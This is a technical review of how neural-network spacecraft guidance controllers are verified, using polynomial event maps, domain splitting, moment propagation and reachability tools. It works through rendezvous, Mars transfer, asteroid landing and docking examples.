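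### Bounding the polynomial

Evans and Armellin use a simple rule to bound the event map. Every power of s lies between −1 and 1, so every term lies between minus and plus the size of its coefficient. In the example, the sizes of the four terms after the constant add up to 0.1006. The polynomial therefore lies in

[0.4472 − 0.1006, 0.4472 + 0.1006] = [0.3466, 0.5478] m/s.

The upper end exceeds the 0.54 m/s limit, so the verdict on the whole region is *unknown*, even though no craft arrives faster than 0.5292 m/s.

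Almost all of this gap comes from the term in s². For the fastest craft, s = −1 and the term lowers the speed by 0.0089 m/s, but the rule allows it to raise the speed by the same amount. The rule treats s and s² as if they could vary independently, which is the dependency problem again.

In this example, an analyst could close the gap without any new polynomials. An even power of s is never negative, so it lies between 0 and 1. With this small change to the rule, the upper bound drops to 0.5384 m/s, which is below the limit. Bounding v² instead of v works even better. If the program squares the event map and drops the terms above order 4, only 0.2 − 0.008δ remains, and its largest value is 0.28. The limit on v² is 0.54², or 0.2916. (The remainder still has to be small enough in both cases.)

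The same idea could help with real requirements, such as the speed limit in the Mars transfer. Evans and Armellin bound the speed relative to the planet, which is the square root of a sum of three squares. They could instead bound the sum and compare it with the square of the speed limit, because the square root adds curvature that loosens the term-by-term bound.

### Estimating the remainder

The lower bound above, 0.3466 m/s, is slightly too high, since the slowest craft arrives at 0.3464 m/s. The bound covers only the polynomial, while the real speed also includes the remainder, the terms above order 4.

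To estimate the remainder, Evans and Armellin add up the absolute values of the coefficients at each order. The example has one coefficient per order, so these sums are 0.4472, 0.0894, 0.0089, 0.0018 and 0.00045. They fit an exponential curve, A·exp(B·i), to the sums at each order i and extrapolate to the next order. They then widen the polynomial's bound by the extrapolated value on both sides. Fitting the curve as a straight line through the logarithms of the sums gives an estimate of about 0.00006 m/s for order 5.

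Wittig, Di Lizia and colleagues introduced the method in *Propagation of Large Uncertainty Sets in Orbital Dynamics by Automatic Domain Splitting* (2015). They chose an exponential because the sizes of the terms shrink exponentially once the region is small enough. They fitted all the available orders, not just the last, because some functions have gaps in their series. The sine series around zero, for example, has no even powers, so an estimate based only on an even order would be zero.

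Wittig and colleagues illustrate the fit on √(1 + x/2), the same kind of function as the gate speed. Fitted to terms up to order 9, their curve predicts the size of the tenth-order term reasonably well. The fit for the gate speed uses only four orders and is less accurate. The true fifth-order term is 0.000125 m/s, and the total error reaches 0.00018 m/s, three times the estimate. The terms shrink tenfold from the first order to the second but only fourfold from the third to the fourth, so a curve fitted to all four falls too steeply at the end. The error can therefore exceed the estimate, although Evans and Armellin describe it as an upper bound.

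### Why halving the region helps so much

By Taylor's theorem, the error of an order-n polynomial within a distance r of its centre is at most C·rⁿ⁺¹. Here C is the largest size of the next derivative in the region, divided by (n + 1)!. If the region is half as wide, the bound becomes

C·(r/2)ⁿ⁺¹ = C·rⁿ⁺¹/2ⁿ⁺¹.

At order 4, halving the region therefore divides the error bound by 2⁵ = 32. At order 9, it divides it by 1,024.

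In the braking example, the formula for v gives the fifth derivative exactly, so we can calculate a true bound on the remainder. The bound is 0.00125 m/s for the whole region and 0.00004 m/s after one split.

The program splits the region in half and computes a new reference flight from the centre of each half. In the nearer half, where δ runs from −10 to 0, the reference flight starts 95 metres from the gate and arrives at 0.4899 m/s. In the farther half, it starts 105 metres away and arrives at 0.4 m/s. The errors below are in micrometres (millionths of a metre) per second, or µm/s.

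| Position error δ | Polynomial bound (m/s) | True range (m/s) | Estimated remainder (µm/s) | Largest true error (µm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 m | 0.3466 to 0.5478 | 0.3464 to 0.5292 | 60 | 180 |
| −10 to 0 m | 0.4472 to 0.5326 | 0.4472 to 0.5292 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0 to 10 m | 0.3464 to 0.4536 | 0.3464 to 0.4472 | 5 | 13 |

The highest upper bound is now about 0.5326 m/s, which is 0.0074 m/s below the 0.54 m/s limit. This margin is nearly 200 times the true bound on the remainder, so the controller meets the limit from every starting position.

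Splitting the region helped here mainly by shrinking the s² term, whose coefficient falls about fourfold with each halving. The remainder was already small compared with the gap between 0.5478 and 0.5292 m/s.

### Automatic domain splitting

Some parts of the region need much smaller pieces than others, so automatic domain splitting divides the region as needed instead of using a uniform grid set in advance. It starts with one polynomial for the whole region. If the estimated remainder exceeds a chosen tolerance, the program cuts the region in two and repeats the process on each half. Evans and Armellin also cap the number of cuts. In their rendezvous case, any one subdomain can result from at most 15 cuts, so the smallest possible subdomain is 1/32,768 of the region.

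With several variables, the program has to choose which variable's range to halve. Halving the range of x divides a term in x³y² by 8, while halving the range of y divides it by 4. The 32-fold reduction at order 4 therefore applies only if the program halves the range of every variable, or if all the error comes from the variable whose range it halves.

To choose which variable to cut, the program takes each one in turn and groups the polynomial's terms by the power of that variable. It adds up the coefficients in each group, fits an exponential curve as before, and extrapolates to the next power. It then cuts the variable with the largest extrapolated value.

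If the craft's starting speed were also uncertain, by ±0.01 m/s, v² would change by about 0.02, while the position error changes it by up to 0.08, four times as much. The fifth-order term in position alone would be about 4⁵, or roughly 1,000, times the one in speed alone, so the program would split the range of positions.

Evans and Armellin write that this choice guarantees that each split has the maximum impact. But Wittig and colleagues point out that the direction in which nearby flights spread apart fastest often lies between the variables' axes, so the program has to split along several of them. Choosing better coordinates for the starting state can reduce the number of pieces.

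Wittig and colleagues tested the method on a body in an elliptical orbit around the Sun, with an exaggerated error in its starting position. After 1.96 revolutions, a single polynomial of order 14 no longer matched the true set of positions and did no better than one of order 6. Automatic splitting described the set accurately with nine polynomials, but needed 23 by 2.81 revolutions. Most of the splits happened near the closest point to the Sun, where gravity changes fastest along the orbit. Small subdomains therefore show where the outcome is most sensitive to the starting state.

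In that work, the program pauses the integration during the flight when the error estimate reaches the tolerance, splits the current polynomial into two with new centres, and continues with both. Flights that stay close together for months share one calculation until they separate. But rewriting a polynomial does not remove the error it already has. In seven tests with tolerances from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, Wittig and colleagues found maximum errors of 22 to 96 times the tolerance.

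Evans and Armellin instead check the estimate at the event and calculate new polynomials around the centre of each half, as in the braking example. The old polynomial's error doesn't carry over to the new ones, but the program has to simulate the flight again.

The splitting rule depends only on the estimated remainder, not on the requirement. With a tolerance of 0.0001 m/s in the braking example, the estimated remainder of 0.00006 m/s would not trigger a split. The program would stop with one polynomial and an upper bound of 0.5478 m/s, and the verdict would stay *unknown* even though one more split would settle it. Evans and Armellin note that a lower tolerance and a higher cap give a finer map. Splitting any piece whose bounds straddle the limit, whatever its estimated remainder, would also make sense.

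### From fixed times to event transition tensors

Event maps grew out of work on asteroids. In *NEO Encounter 2029*, a study for the European Space Agency, Bernelli-Zazzera, Lavagna and colleagues (2009) used differential algebra and Taylor models to predict an asteroid's orbit. In *Asteroid Close Encounters Characterization Using Differential Algebra*, Armellin, Di Lizia and Bernelli Zazzera (2010) used map inversion to express the asteroid Apophis's closest distance to Earth in 2029 as a polynomial in its starting state. They then ran a Monte Carlo analysis by evaluating the polynomial thousands of times, which is much faster than integrating thousands of orbits.

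In their 2018 stability paper, Izzo and colleagues applied Taylor maps to a network controller, but at fixed times. Their simulated quadcopter had five state variables and flew 4 metres sideways to a hover. At order 7, each polynomial had 791 terms. When they ran the map to one and a half times the optimal flight time, all its coefficients had shrunk below 0.001, so they concluded that, to that precision, every flight starting close enough to the reference ends at the hover.

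For a starting error of 0.1 in every variable, the map was accurate at most times but failed "catastrophically" around 2 seconds, close to the optimal arrival time of 2.06 seconds. This is probably because the network's commands change quickly as the quadcopter arrives and starts to hover. At a fixed time near arrival, some flights are already hovering while others are still manoeuvring, and one polynomial fits both poorly.

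A map at a fixed time works for a quadcopter that settles into a hover, because the exact time stops mattering. Origer and colleagues moved to event maps because a fixed-time map can't check a speed limit at 1 km above an asteroid.

*Nonlinear Propagation of Non-Gaussian Uncertainties* (Acciarini, Lloyd and colleagues, 2024) calls the coefficients of such a map "event transition tensors". The name extends "state transition matrix", the standard spaceflight term for the first derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. Second derivatives need three indices instead of two, so they form a tensor rather than a matrix.

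In 2025, Izzo and colleagues automated the calculation for any smooth system that contains a neural network. They rescale time so that every flight runs from 0 to 1, which makes the real duration T a parameter in the equations. They also add an equation for the value of the event condition along the flight. Integrating the equations gives the final state and the event value as polynomials in the starting deviations and in T. Inverting the event polynomial gives the change in T needed for each flight to reach the event. Substituting this change into the polynomial for the final state gives the event map.

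Acciarini and colleagues write out extra differential equations for the derivatives, called variational equations, and integrate them alongside the motion, whereas Evans and Armellin replace the simulator's arithmetic. Earlier researchers had dismissed variational equations as too slow at high order, partly because they counted the same mixed derivative several times, even though differentiating by x and then y gives the same result as y and then x. For six state variables at order 5, they expected 55,986 equations, but Acciarini and colleagues need only 2,772 and found the approach as fast as differential algebra. Both methods give the same polynomial when they use the same integration scheme.

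The larger difference is in how the two groups use the map. Evans and Armellin divide up the region and look for the worst case in each piece. The European Space Agency group keeps one polynomial around one reference flight and uses it to calculate the distribution of outcomes. If every position error in the braking example is equally likely, the average of s² is 1/3, the average of s⁴ is 1/5, and the odd powers average zero. The mean gate speed is therefore

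0.44721 − 0.00894/3 − 0.00045/5 = 0.4441 m/s,

which matches the exact value to four decimal places without any sampling. The variance follows in the same way from the square of the polynomial. This suits requirements stated as percentages, whereas the term-by-term bounds suit worst-case requirements.

### How far one polynomial can reach

A single Taylor polynomial is only useful where its series converges. In the braking example, a craft that starts 125 metres away stops exactly at the gate, and one that starts farther away never reaches it. The series, centred on 100 metres, therefore converges only for position errors of up to 25 metres. The same limit applies to craft that start closer, even though they pass the gate normally. A craft that starts 70 metres away (δ = −30) passes the gate at 0.66 m/s, but the polynomial's predictions do not converge to that speed as its order increases.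 The error shrinks to about 0.013 m/s at order 8 and then grows with every further order.

The European Space Agency group estimates this radius with the Cauchy–Hadamard test, which takes the kth root of the size of the order-k coefficient, and keeps the starting errors within that estimate. Acciarini and colleagues found this test steadier than the ratio test, which divides one coefficient by the next. Both tests give the exact radius only in the limit of infinitely many terms. For the order-4 gate-speed polynomial, the true radius is 25 metres, but the ratio test gives 40 metres and the Cauchy–Hadamard test gives 69. Both estimates are too large, so an analyst who relied on either would use the polynomial where it fails.

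Automatic splitting is less prone to this problem because each piece has its own centre. But it uses the fitted curve to detect when a piece is too large, and that curve also comes from a few coefficients.

### What the method requires

The equations of motion and the network must be smooth. The error bound at order 4 requires the map from starting state to event to have five continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero. A hard limit on thrust or an engine that switches on at a set distance also creates a kink. If every flight in a subdomain crosses the switch without grazing it, and in the same order relative to other events, an analyst can treat the switch as a separate event and join the maps before and after it. Flights on different sides of a switch need separate polynomials.

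In Evans and Armellin's equations, the network updates its command continuously. Flight software that holds each command for a second or more produces a slightly different path. The method can handle this too if the simulation holds the command polynomial constant between updates, because the state at the end of each hold is still a smooth function of the state at the beginning.

The event condition must also be changing at a nonzero rate when the craft reaches the event. In the braking example, the inversion divides by the speed at the gate, 0.4472, so if the reference craft came to rest exactly at the gate, it would divide by zero. The code in heyoka's tutorial stops with an error if the linear part of the map is not invertible.

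Slow crossings reduce the range over which the series converges well before that point. If the planned start were 124 metres from the gate instead of 100, the craft would arrive at 0.089 m/s, and the series would converge only for position errors of up to 1 metre. The slow arrivals that are good for the mission may therefore need the most subdomains.

For a closest approach, a clean crossing means the distance starts to grow again at a definite rate. If a chaser arrives and hovers, its distance hardly changes for minutes, and a tiny change in the starting state can greatly shift the time of closest approach.

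The event map can also describe the wrong event for some starting states, because it follows the crossing that the reference flight makes. Suppose the reference flight passes the target twice and comes closest on the second pass, while a flight from the edge of the same subdomain comes closest on the first. The map describes the second pass for both flights, and its coefficients may still look well behaved. Running a few ordinary simulations from the corners of each subdomain and comparing their event times with the map's predictions would catch many such cases.

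## Results on rendezvous, interplanetary transfers and landings

Two groups have applied event maps to neural networks that guide spacecraft. Evans and Armellin looked for the worst flight from a region of starting positions, first in a rendezvous and then in a transfer to Mars. The European Space Agency (ESA) group calculated the distribution of arrival states and used it to estimate the percentage of asteroid landings that would meet a speed limit.

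### A rendezvous in the orbital plane

Evans and Armellin's rendezvous network takes the chaser's two position and two velocity coordinates and returns a thrust direction. It has five hidden layers of 32 sine neurons and about 4,450 parameters. They trained it by imitation on 10 million states from about 100,000 minimum-time trajectories. They generated these trajectories quickly with a polynomial map from their earlier work. They wanted a controller good enough to demonstrate the method and searched only briefly for a better one.

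A minimum-time flight uses full thrust throughout, so the network chooses only the thrust direction and cannot switch the engine off. On a real mission, the thrusters would shut down or another controller would take over once the chaser was close enough. The analysis therefore evaluates each flight at the moment when the combined miss L is smallest, and accepts the flight if L ≤ 1 at that moment (the slightly loose tolerance discussed earlier).

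The planned start is 500 metres from the target along both the x and y axes, with position errors of up to ±55 metres in x and ±150 metres in y. With polynomials of order 4, the program divided this rectangle of possible starting positions into 35 subdomains. It accepted 30 of them, covering 92.2% of the rectangle, because the upper bound on L was at most 1. The other five did not pass, with bounds as high as 2.33.

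The five rejected pieces all lie along one edge of the rectangle. Every start with x up to 541.25 metres passed, which covers seven eighths of the rectangle and leaves a strip 13.75 metres wide. The worst bounds came from the two ends of this strip. The rejected area is 7.8% of the rectangle, or five sixty-fourths, so the strip was probably divided into eight equal pieces, each 13.75 by 37.5 metres, of which five were rejected.

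The 92.2% is a share of the rectangle's area, not a probability of success. If every position in the rectangle were equally likely, at least 92.2% of flights would succeed. If the errors instead followed independent bell curves, cut off at the rectangle's edges three standard deviations from the centre, only 1.1% of flights would start in the strip, so at least 98.9% would succeed. But if a navigation bias always put the chaser about 50 metres too far out in x, nearly every flight would start in the strip, and the map would guarantee success for very few flights.

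The subdomains that Evans and Armellin reject should be labelled *unknown* rather than unsafe, because rejection means only that the upper end of a computed bound exceeds 1. Some of the excess may come from the term-by-term rule, which also gave too high a speed in the braking example, and they give no starting state from which the flight fails. The bound also limits how bad a failure could be. With L at most 2.33, at some moment the chaser is within 10.8 metres of the target and moving at no more than 2.2 cm/s relative to it. A controller for the final approach might well be able to correct that.

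If every flight from the five rejected pieces failed, Monte Carlo testing with 37 random starts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The map is more useful for the other 92.2% of starts. If the estimated remainders are large enough, it rules out small regions of failing starts there that thousands of random flights could miss.

Evans and Armellin do not compare their bounds with simulated flights of the network, and they give no run times for either case. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the 2.33 is conservatism, or whether the map took more computing than a large simulation campaign would have. A few hundred simulated flights from each rejected piece would have largely answered the first question.

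### From Earth to Mars

The second network steers a spacecraft that leaves Earth in April 2023 and should reach Mars about 1,114 days later. It has five hidden layers of 64 neurons with sine activations, about 17,000 parameters in total, and its seven inputs are position, velocity and mass. As in the rendezvous, only the starting position varies, with errors of up to 125,000 km in x and y (about a third of the distance to the Moon) and 25,000 km in z.

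The program produced 478 subdomains, compared with 35 for the rendezvous. This may be because the region has three dimensions instead of two, the flight lasts years instead of hours, and Evans and Armellin set a much smaller error tolerance (10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴). The count alone doesn't show which of these mattered most.

The requirement is the entry speed limit described earlier, about 326 m/s, which is 10% higher than the fastest sampled optimal trajectory (296.25 m/s). The 10,000 samples were used to set this limit and do not test the network.

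Many of the subdomains failed. Errors towards negative x and positive y stayed within the limit, while errors towards positive x and negative y exceeded it, and the excess grew with the size of the error. Errors in z made little difference. Evans and Armellin don't give the accepted share of the region, so there is no figure to compare with the 92.2%.

They also report that even an infinitesimal error towards positive x and negative y moves the spacecraft into a rejected subdomain. Part of this apparent sensitivity comes from how the program splits the region. The planned start is at the centre, and the first cut along each axis passes through the centre, so the start lies on a border between subdomains. The smallest step across that border leads into a subdomain that may be very large. If the maximum of 12 cuts were divided evenly among the three axes, the subdomain would still be 15,625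 km long in x and y.

The bound for that subdomain has to cover its worst state, which may be thousands of kilometres from the planned start. Arrival speed changes smoothly with starting position, so a spacecraft that starts one kilometre off plan arrives at almost the planned speed. If a subdomain on the other side of the border passed, the planned start meets the limit, and starts right beside it can exceed the limit only slightly.

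Even so, the verified region on the map doesn't fully surround the planned start, and an operator would want it to. Evans and Armellin say one could argue that the controller is inadequate for safe operation, and that it may need retraining and reassessment.

The single speed limit makes the pattern harder to interpret because the optimal entry speed also depends on the starting position. If the optimum is highest for errors towards positive x and negative y, a network that always exceeded it by the same amount would fail there first. Where the optimum is low, the network could exceed it by much more and still pass. Evans and Armellin already have a polynomial map of the optimal trajectories, so they could subtract the optimal entry speed from the network's and bound the difference, which would separate the network's errors from the difficulty of the starting position.

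*Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* gives entry speeds for two other transfers, which help in judging whether a 10% margin is reasonable for a network trained by imitation. Both transfers were flown from the planned start with no errors. The last column applies Evans and Armellin's rule to the single optimal flight in each case.

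| Transfer | Optimal flight | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Optimum plus 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt to a circular orbit, minimum time | 422 m/s | 386 m/s | 440 m/s | 464 m/s |
| Earth to Mars, minimum fuel | 962 m/s | 1,502 m/s | 380 m/s | 1,059 m/s |

The imitation network for the Mars transfer would fail the velocity requirement by more than 400 m/s. It arrives almost six days early and saves 14.5 kg of propellant, but leaves the next stage of guidance with much more speed to remove. The reinforcement-trained network arrives at a lower speed than the optimum because its reward also counted the velocity change still needed to reach Mars. This transfer differs from Evans and Armellin's because it takes less than a year and allows the engine to throttle. Still, these results make it plausible that many of the subdomains they rejected contain real violations and were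 not rejected only because the bounds were loose.

### Passing a distribution through the polynomial

The ESA group needed percentages, so it instead averaged the event map's polynomial term by term. As in the braking example, this gives the mean arrival speed. The average of a power of a variable is called a moment.

Acciarini and colleagues get the moments of a starting error s from its moment generating function, M(t) = E[eᵗˢ], where E stands for the average. Expanding the exponential gives

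M(t) = 1 + t E[s] + t² E[s²]/2 + t³ E[s³]/6 + …,

so the kth derivative of M at t = 0 is the kth moment. For the even distribution between −1 and 1, M(t) = (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(2t) = 1 + t²/6 + t⁴/120 + …. Its second derivative at zero is 1/3 and its fourth is 1/5, the averages of s² and s⁴ used in the braking example. Textbooks list these functions for the common distributions. When errors are independent, the program multiplies their moments, so the average of s₁²s₂² is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

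The moments depend only on the starting distribution, so an engineer can compute them once and then replace a uniform distribution with a normal one without simulating new flights.

Acciarini and colleagues calculate the spread of the outcomes from second moments, which require multiplying two polynomials. The product of two order-4 polynomials has terms up to order 8, and they keep all of these terms because truncating the product to order 4 would reduce accuracy.

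One test of the method used a spacecraft in a circular orbit, with starting position errors of up to 1% of the orbit's radius and a slightly uncertain strength of gravity. The test compared the method's results after one revolution with 10 million simulated flights. A first-order map got the spread wrong. Second- and third-order maps came close, and a fourth-order map matched the simulations to within 1% in each of the first three moments. Computing the polynomial took orders of magnitude less time than running the simulations. In a similar test in low Earth orbit that included the flattening of the Earth, going from fourth to fifth order made little difference.

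### From moments to a percentage

To calculate what percentage of flights exceed a limit, an analyst needs the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and standard deviation. The usual shortcut is to assume a normal distribution, or bell curve.

The braking example shows how inaccurate a normal approximation can be. If all position errors from −10 to 10 metres are equally likely, the gate speed has a mean of 0.444 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.052 m/s. The table compares the true share of flights that exceed each of three possible speed limits with the share that a normal distribution predicts.

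| Speed limit | True share above it | Normal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m/s | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| 0.52 m/s | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| 0.54 m/s | 0% | 3.4% |

With a limit of 0.54 m/s, the estimate predicts failures that never happen, because the fastest craft arrives at 0.5292 m/s but a normal distribution has no upper limit. With a limit of 0.50 m/s, it underestimates the number of failures by almost a quarter. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, even though the mean and standard deviation are correct.

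### The asteroid landing

Origer and colleagues made this assumption in their 2024 study of a landing on the asteroid Psyche. The spacecraft had to be moving at no more than 15 m/s at an altitude of 1 km in at least 95% of cases. Only its starting mass was uncertain, with a uniform distribution between 335 and 370 kg.

The event map gave a mean arrival velocity of (−7.98, 6.80, −0.42) m/s, a speed of about 10.5 m/s. The standard deviations of the three components were about 1.57, 1.22 and 0.03 m/s. Origer and colleagues drew samples from a normal distribution with this mean and the corresponding covariance matrix. The speed was at most 15 m/s in 98% of the samples, so they judged that the network met the requirement.

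The true percentage may well be higher. The x and y components are almost perfectly correlated, as expected when only one quantity varies, so the arrival velocities lie nearly on a line. If velocity also changes roughly in proportion to mass, the velocities are spread evenly along that line and end √3 standard deviations from the mean. The fastest arrival would then be at about 13.9 m/s, and every flight would meet the limit. In that case, the 2% of failures would come entirely from the tail of the bell curve.

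Origer and colleagues' own simulations also suggest this. They report that the network can handle mass errors of up to 65 kg, far more than the 17.5 kg or so in the requirement, and they counted a landing as a success only if it met the same speed limit. (The proportional relationship can't hold that far out, though. It would predict about 23 m/s for an error of 65 kg.)

Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, however, the mean and covariance guarantee a success rate of only 84%, not 95%. The limit is about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean along the line, and by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution, up to 16% of flights could lie beyond it.

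Here the assumption was also unnecessary. Mass is the only uncertain quantity, so an engineer could evaluate the polynomial for arrival speed at a few thousand masses between 335 and 370 kg and count the failures. This takes almost no computing because each evaluation replaces a simulated landing.

Origer and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced statistics and higher moments would be appropriate. The third moment, for example, shows whether the distribution is asymmetric. They checked their covariance against 20,000 simulated flights, but that check doesn't test the assumption of a normal distribution behind the 98% figure.

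Acciarini and colleagues developed the moment method partly to avoid assuming a normal distribution at the start of a flight, but the landing study assumes one at the end. *Analytical Confidence Boundaries for Non-Gaussian Uncertainty in Perturbed Spacecraft Dynamics* (2026) computes a bent and twisted three-dimensional boundary around a spacecraft's likely positions to avoid the assumption there too. In tests near the Moon and the asteroid Apophis, this method was as accurate as a large Monte Carlo campaign and took less time.

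### How large the starting errors can be

These percentages all depend on the polynomial being accurate over the whole range of starting errors. Origer and colleagues therefore used the Cauchy–Hadamard test to estimate the radius of convergence for each state variable. For the transfer from the asteroid belt, the estimated radius for the starting position along z is about 7.5 million km, roughly 20 times the distance from Earth to the Moon.

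They obtained this figure with polynomials of order 8. Higher orders soon become impractical, because order 8 already takes about 18,000 equations for six state variables. The test greatly overestimated the radius in the braking example but has done better on real orbits. Acciarini and colleagues tried it on seven periodic orbits, six in the Earth–Moon system and one near Saturn's moon Enceladus, and the polynomial stayed very accurate for starting errors within the estimated radius.

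For comparison, Origer and colleagues simulated 10,000 random perturbations of each state variable, one variable at a time, and looked for the largest range in which every flight succeeded. A transfer succeeded if it reached the target planet's sphere of influence, and a landing succeeded if it reached an altitude of 1 km at no more than 15 m/s. The simulated ranges were always wider than the estimated radii. They expected this because the series converges to a real arrival state inside the true radius, so the flight must reach the event.

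They conclude that the transfer network can handle errors of 3 million km in position and 0.3 km/s in velocity, which should be well over what a real mission needs. For the landing, they give errors of 3 km in position, 1 m/s in velocity and 65 kg in mass.

These ranges apply to one variable at a time, and errors that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. In the braking example, a craft that starts at 1 m/s reaches the gate if its position error is below 25 metres. One that starts exactly 100 metres away reaches it if its speed is less than 0.106 m/s too low. A craft with 60% of both errors starts 115 metres away at 0.937 m/s and stops short of the gate, because its squared speed is 0.88 m²/s² and it needs 0.92 m²/s².

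The 10,000 successes for each variable therefore bound the failure rate only when that variable alone has an error, but a spacecraft normally has errors in all its variables after launch. A second campaign that varied all of them together would need no more runs than the first.

ESA's transfer network tolerates position errors of 3 million km and Evans and Armellin's tolerates 125,000 km, but these figures can't be compared directly because the tests differed. ESA counted any flight that reached the sphere of influence as a success, while Evans and Armellin also limited the entry speed and let all three position errors vary together. ESA's spacecraft also starts much farther from the Sun, in the asteroid belt.

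### Later landing studies

The ESA group has since used event maps to study a predator–prey model, networks that give optimal feedback, and landing trajectories in a three-body system. The paper, *High-order expansion of neural ordinary differential equation flows* (Izzo, Origer and colleagues), appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Science Advances* that December.

*Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* includes a landing on comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko. A 100 kg spacecraft starts about 8.7 km from the comet's centre and must arrive within 5 metres of the landing site at no more than 0.05 m/s. From the planned start, the network trained by behavioural cloning touched down 102 metres from the site at 0.119 m/s. The network trained by reinforcement learning arrived within 5 metres of the site.

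The imitation network learned from examples based on a path found by an optimal control solver. That path goes one and a half times around the comet, as seen from the comet's rotating surface, and takes 15.7 hours. The reinforcement-trained network found a path that goes only halfway around, takes 11.6 hours and uses slightly less propellant. The solver's path was only a local optimum, better than similar paths but not the best overall. Checking a bound on the arrival speed would not reveal this, because a controller can meet every limit while following a needlessly long route.

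The moments of the arrival states can also help to improve a controller, because the spread of these states depends smoothly on the network's weights and a training algorithm can reduce it directly. ESA's project page *Robust Neural Control* (2025), which uses the 67P landing as its example, describes adjusting a trained network so that uncertain starting states and disturbances scatter the arrivals less.

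## Where set-based tools fail: docking, dimension and time horizon

The spacecraft docking problem in the yearly competition has four state variables, linear equations of motion and a time horizon of only 40 seconds, but none of the competing tools has verified it in full. In the 2026 competition, two tools verified a controller for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine what these tools can verify.

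### The docking problem

A 12 kg chaser moves in the orbital plane of its target. If F₁ and F₂ are the thruster forces in newtons, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations become

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + F₁/12,  ÿ = −2nẋ + F₂/12,

with n = 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. Once a second, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons takes the chaser's position and velocity and sets the two forces. Its activations are tanh, and another tanh at the output keeps each force between −1 and 1 newton. The orbital terms matter little here. At the start they accelerate the chaser by less than 1 mm/s², while the thrusters can manage 83 mm/s² along each axis.

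Both coordinates start anywhere between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocity components anywhere between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. For 40 seconds, the chaser must obey the speed limit

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²).

The limit is 0.2 m/s at the target and rises by about 2 mm/s per metre of distance. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which uses the same task, counts an arrival faster than 0.2 m/s as a crash. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) relates the limit's slope, 2n, to the ellipses that a chaser can follow around its target without thrust. On an ellipse centred on the target, x = A sin(nt) and y = 2A cos(nt), and the chaser's speed never exceeds 2n times its distance from the target. A chaser coasting on such an ellipse therefore stays at least 0.2 m/s below the limit.

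CORA ran for 95 seconds and returned *unknown*. Its simulated flights looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the enclosure "explodes over time". JuliaReach also returned *unknown*, after 7 seconds, although simulations again suggested that the controller is safe. Its developers got a proof after halving the range of each velocity component to ±0.14 m/s, which leaves a quarter of the starting region's volume. CROWN-Reach and immrax have no docking result in the competition.

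### A margin of seven millimetres per second

The nearest corner of the starting region, at x = y = 70, lies 98.99 metres from the target. The speed limit there is

0.2 + 0.002054 × 98.99 = 0.4033 m/s.

The fastest chaser starts at 0.28 × √2 = 0.3960 m/s, which leaves a margin of only about 0.007 m/s before the network issues a command. Halving the velocities lowers the highest starting speed to 0.1980 m/s and increases the margin to 0.205 m/s, 28 times as large.

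Full thrust along both axes changes the speed by up to 0.118 m/s in one second. If the velocities were halved, no command could break the limit during the first second, so a proof would not need to cover the network until its second command. In the full problem, full thrust in the wrong direction would break the limit after about 0.06 seconds. If the fastest chaser held its speed for that first second, an error of 0.06 newtons along each axis in the enclosure would use up the whole margin.

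The chaser can't coast either. If it heads straight for the target from the nearest corner at 0.3960 m/s with its thrusters off, the speed limit falls by about 0.8 mm/s every second as the distance shrinks, while the chaser's speed falls by less than 0.2 mm/s. The chaser exceeds the limit after about 11 seconds, so a proof over 40 seconds has to show that the network brakes. The braking needed is less than 1% of the available thrust, but the bounds have to be tight enough to show it.

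Random simulations are unlikely to test this corner. Only 1/40,000 of the region consists of starts with both velocity components within 5% of their largest size and both coordinates within 3.6 metres of their smallest value, so 1,000 random flights have a 2.5% chance of including one. Simulating the region's 16 corners would be a better test. The script in JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* includes corners, but they are those of the region with halved velocities.

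### Is the nonlinear speed limit to blame?

Sasaki and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. They describe the motion and the controller as comparatively simple.

Checking the speed limit is easy once a tool has an enclosure. On a box, the highest speed comes from the largest velocity components and the lowest limit from the smallest distances. Each variable appears only once in the formula, so interval arithmetic gives the exact answer for the box. JuliaReach draws a box around each computed set and compares the highest speed with the lowest limit. In one run with halved velocities, this check took 0.02 of the 1.95 seconds. The limit's nonlinearity doesn't explain CORA's failure well either, because an enclosure that grows without control would also fail a check against a linear speed limit.

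The smaller docking problem from Wang and colleagues has the same nonlinear limit, and three tools proved it: CORA in 33.5 seconds, JuliaReach in 37.3 and POLAR-Express in 45.5. Two others, Verisig 2.0 and the baseline that combines α,β-CROWN with Flow\*, returned *unknown* after more than 50 minutes each.

| | Full problem | Halved velocities | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each starting coordinate | 70 to 106 m | 70 to 106 m | 24 to 26 m |
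| Each velocity component | −0.28 to 0.28 m/s | −0.14 to 0.14 m/s | exactly −0.1378 m/s |
| Hidden neurons | 512 | 512 | 128 |
| Commands | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Smallest margin at the start | 0.007 m/s | 0.205 m/s | 0.075 m/s |
| Proved by | no tool | JuliaReach | CORA, JuliaReach, POLAR-Express |

The smaller problem runs for three times as many commands as the full problem but is easier in every other respect. Its square of starting positions has 1/324 of the area, its velocity is fixed, its network is smaller and its margin is ten times as large. Tools can therefore handle the nonlinear limit, but this comparison cannot establish which of the other differences makes the full problem so hard.

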